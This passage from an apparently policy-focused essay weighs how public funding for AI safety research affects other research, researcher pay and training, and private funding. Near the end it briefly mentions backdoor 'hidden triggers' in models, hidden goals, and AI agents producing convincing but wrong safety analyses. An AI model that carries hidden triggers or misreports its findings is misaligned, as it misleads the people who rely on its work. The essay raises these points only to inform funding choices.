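| Falls 5% | $95 million | $46.5 million | −$95 million | −$46.5 million |
| Stays flat | $100 million | $50 million | −$50 million | −$50 million |
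| Grows 5% | $105 million | $53.5 million | −$5 million | −$53.5 million |
| Grows 10% | $110 million | $57 million | +$40 million | −$57 million |

In a growing budget, hardly anyone has to lose a grant they already had to make room for a new priority. Other research still gives up about as much as in a flat budget, but it gives up an increase, which people notice less. In 2023, for example, Congress gave NSF roughly $1 billion more, and about half went to the technology directorate. Most of the older directorates grew by 3% to 5% over two years, less than inflation, but the actual losses came only in 2026, after the growth had stopped.

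A funder that wants to avoid cutting existing work could give safety half of each year's increase until safety's share reaches 10%. With growth of 5% a year, the funder in the example would reach that share in the fourth year, and other research would grow by about 2.6% a year until then. But safety would get nothing extra in a flat budget. NSF may well face one, since Widder calculates that its 2026 budget has almost exactly the same purchasing power as its 2006 budget. Four times between 2002 and 2022, Congress authorised a doubling of NSF's funding, but it never provided the money.

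Someone therefore has to decide whether $50 million of extra safety research is worth more than the $50 million of other research it replaces. The loss is probably smaller than the average value of a grant suggests, because a sensible funder would drop its weakest projects first. But NSF rejects most proposals, including many good ones, so even the weakest project it funds may be quite strong. And if officials cut every programme by the same percentage, the cuts may not fall on the weakest projects.

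### Whether researchers would move

Funding for safety research can grow faster than the number of people qualified to do it. If that number stays fixed for a few years, extra funding may simply raise their pay.

The economist Austan Goolsbee found evidence of this in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He compared survey data on the pay of American scientists and engineers with changes in government research spending. Pay rose when spending rose, especially for groups such as physicists and aeronautical engineers who did a lot of defence work. Since most research money pays salaries, he concluded that the usual estimates of the amount of research that government spending buys could be 30% to 50% too high. If the same were true of the example above, the new $50 million would buy research worth only $33 million to $38 million at the old rates of pay.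 Companies that received no government money would also have to pay their scientists more, and might hire fewer.

The effect on AI could be smaller or larger than this. Private companies employ so many AI researchers that $50 million would barely change pay across the field. Universities also pay doctoral students on fixed scales that don't rise when one subject gets more grants. But far fewer people can lead a safety project. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, invited only 515 experts to their survey. A large new fund that required experienced safety researchers could easily spend much of its money competing for the same few hundred people.

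The alternative is to persuade researchers from other subjects to switch. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated what this costs at NIH, which often invites proposals on a specific topic and sets money aside for them. He compared the text of these invitations with scientists' earlier work and examined how the money on offer affected who applied. Scientists mostly applied when the topic was close to their existing work, and getting one to move even a little further took substantial expected funding. But the scientists who pursued these targeted grants also seemed more productive, and Myers thought this might more than make up for the extra cost.

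This may help explain why so many of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants went to people from control theory and formal methods, who had little new to learn. A database expert would have had to learn much more to write a competitive proposal about deceptive chatbots, and could have lost a year of publications in the process. A funder that wants research on a topic far from existing fields should probably expect to pay for the year researchers spend learning it.

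When a good cryptographer switches to AI safety, cryptography loses her students and her knowledge as well as her grant money. Budget figures don't include the loss of students and knowledge, which matters most in small fields where two or three people teach most of the new researchers.

### Whether public money replaces private money

If NSF pays for a project that a company or a donor would have funded anyway, the public money adds less than it appears to. Economists have studied this mainly for companies, and their results differ. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of estimates in *Is public R&D a complement or substitute for private R&D?* (2000). In 11 of 33 cases, public research money replaced private money overall. This happened in 9 of 19 studies of individual firms and 2 of 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

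The difference makes sense, because a firm that receives a grant may cut its own spending while other firms build on the results. But many of the older studies couldn't establish whether public funding caused changes in private spending, because a government may fund an industry that looks promising and companies may invest more in it for the same reason.

Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen later tried to solve this problem in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* by using changes in defence research budgets, which often happen for military reasons that have little to do with an industry's prospects. In their data from rich countries, a 10% rise in government-funded research led to about 5% more privately funded research. The extra private spending paid for more research workers, not just higher wages, which makes Goolsbee's result less worrying over the longer run.

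This evidence applies only indirectly to university grants for AI safety, because defence money mostly goes to companies that hope to sell the result, while much safety research has no obvious buyer. A grant's topic is probably a better guide to whether it would replace private work. A public grant for research on training with human feedback could easily replace work that AI companies would have done anyway, whereas one for research on interactions between AI systems would have little private work to replace.

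Donors are different because their money usually remains available when the government takes over a project. A foundation that no longer needs to pay for one interpretability laboratory can fund another, or something too unconventional for NSF. Public money then increases total funding, though the donor decides where the increase goes. The field would lose the foundation's money only if the foundation decided that the government had solved the problem and left. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, since philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown quickly since governments began to fund it.

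### Making the new priority cheaper

One way to limit the losses to other research is to add safety work to projects that NSF already funds. The professor with the image software could test whether it can detect pictures unlike any it was trained on. She already has the model, the data and the students, so this might take one student a few months. Giving 100 such projects an extra $40,000 each would cost NSF $4 million, about as much as seven average Future CoRe awards. Nobody would have to change fields, though some researchers might become interested in safety.

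However, a hundred small additions can't replace sustained work on a hard problem, because none of them would pay for a team to spend three years studying how a language model works internally. Some applicants would also accept the $40,000 for tests they had already planned. Small additions suit problems where good methods exist but few people use them.

Another reply is that the supply of researchers isn't fixed, because a funder can pay to train more. After 30 years, the genome project's ethics programme still spent about 18% of its budget on training. The same share of the $50 million would be $9 million a year. If a doctoral student costs $90,000 a year including tuition, that would support 100 students at a time.

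NSF already runs something similar in a neighbouring subject. In July 2026 it announced scholarships in AI and cybersecurity at 14 colleges and universities, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*. Part of the training covers how to build AI systems that withstand attacks. Students must then work for a government organisation for at least as long as they held the scholarship. This requirement would help agencies that need people to test AI, but it delays graduates who want to start a university research group.

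Training new researchers is slow. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably not lead her own projects until well into the 2030s. Training also doesn't completely avoid crowding out other research, because some of the 100 students would otherwise have studied another part of computer science. The total number of researchers grows only if the scholarships attract people who would have left research or never entered it.

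The newest reply is that AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. Suppose a team wants to find hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Today a student writes the code for one detection method, runs it for a few days, studies the failures and tries again. If AI agents could do most of this, the team could test dozens of methods in parallel. The shortage of trained people would then matter less, and computing power could become the main limit. A funder can buy computing power from a cloud company without waiting the ten years it takes to train an experienced researcher, and without taking it from another university department.

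That would change what other research loses, but it would still lose something. Computing still has to be paid for from somebody's budget, and where universities share a public computing facility, climate scientists and biologists can't use the hours given to safety research. The sums could also be large, since a team with agents that run continuously can always think of another experiment. The Alignment Project's cloud credits, roughly £83,000 per team, might not last long.

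How well this works probably depends on the problem. Agents can make fast progress when a computer can score each attempt, as it can with planted triggers, because the researchers know where they put them. A claim that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to score. An agent could produce a convincing but wrong analysis, which in safety research may lead people to trust a dangerous system. Somebody competent has to check the work, so the shortage of experts could move from running experiments to reviewing them.

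Automation would also help capability research, perhaps more than it helps safety research, because a higher score on a standard test is the kind of goal an AI agent can pursue alone. Safety research could therefore fall further behind capability research even as it becomes cheaper.

A funder would be unwise to plan around either outcome. If it spends everything on doctoral students, it may find in five years that it needed computing power, and if it relies on automation, it may have nobody able to check the results. A practical compromise is to let grantees move money between salaries and computing during a project without asking permission each time. This takes no money from other research, and the teams doing the work will probably be the first to notice whether they lack people or computing power.
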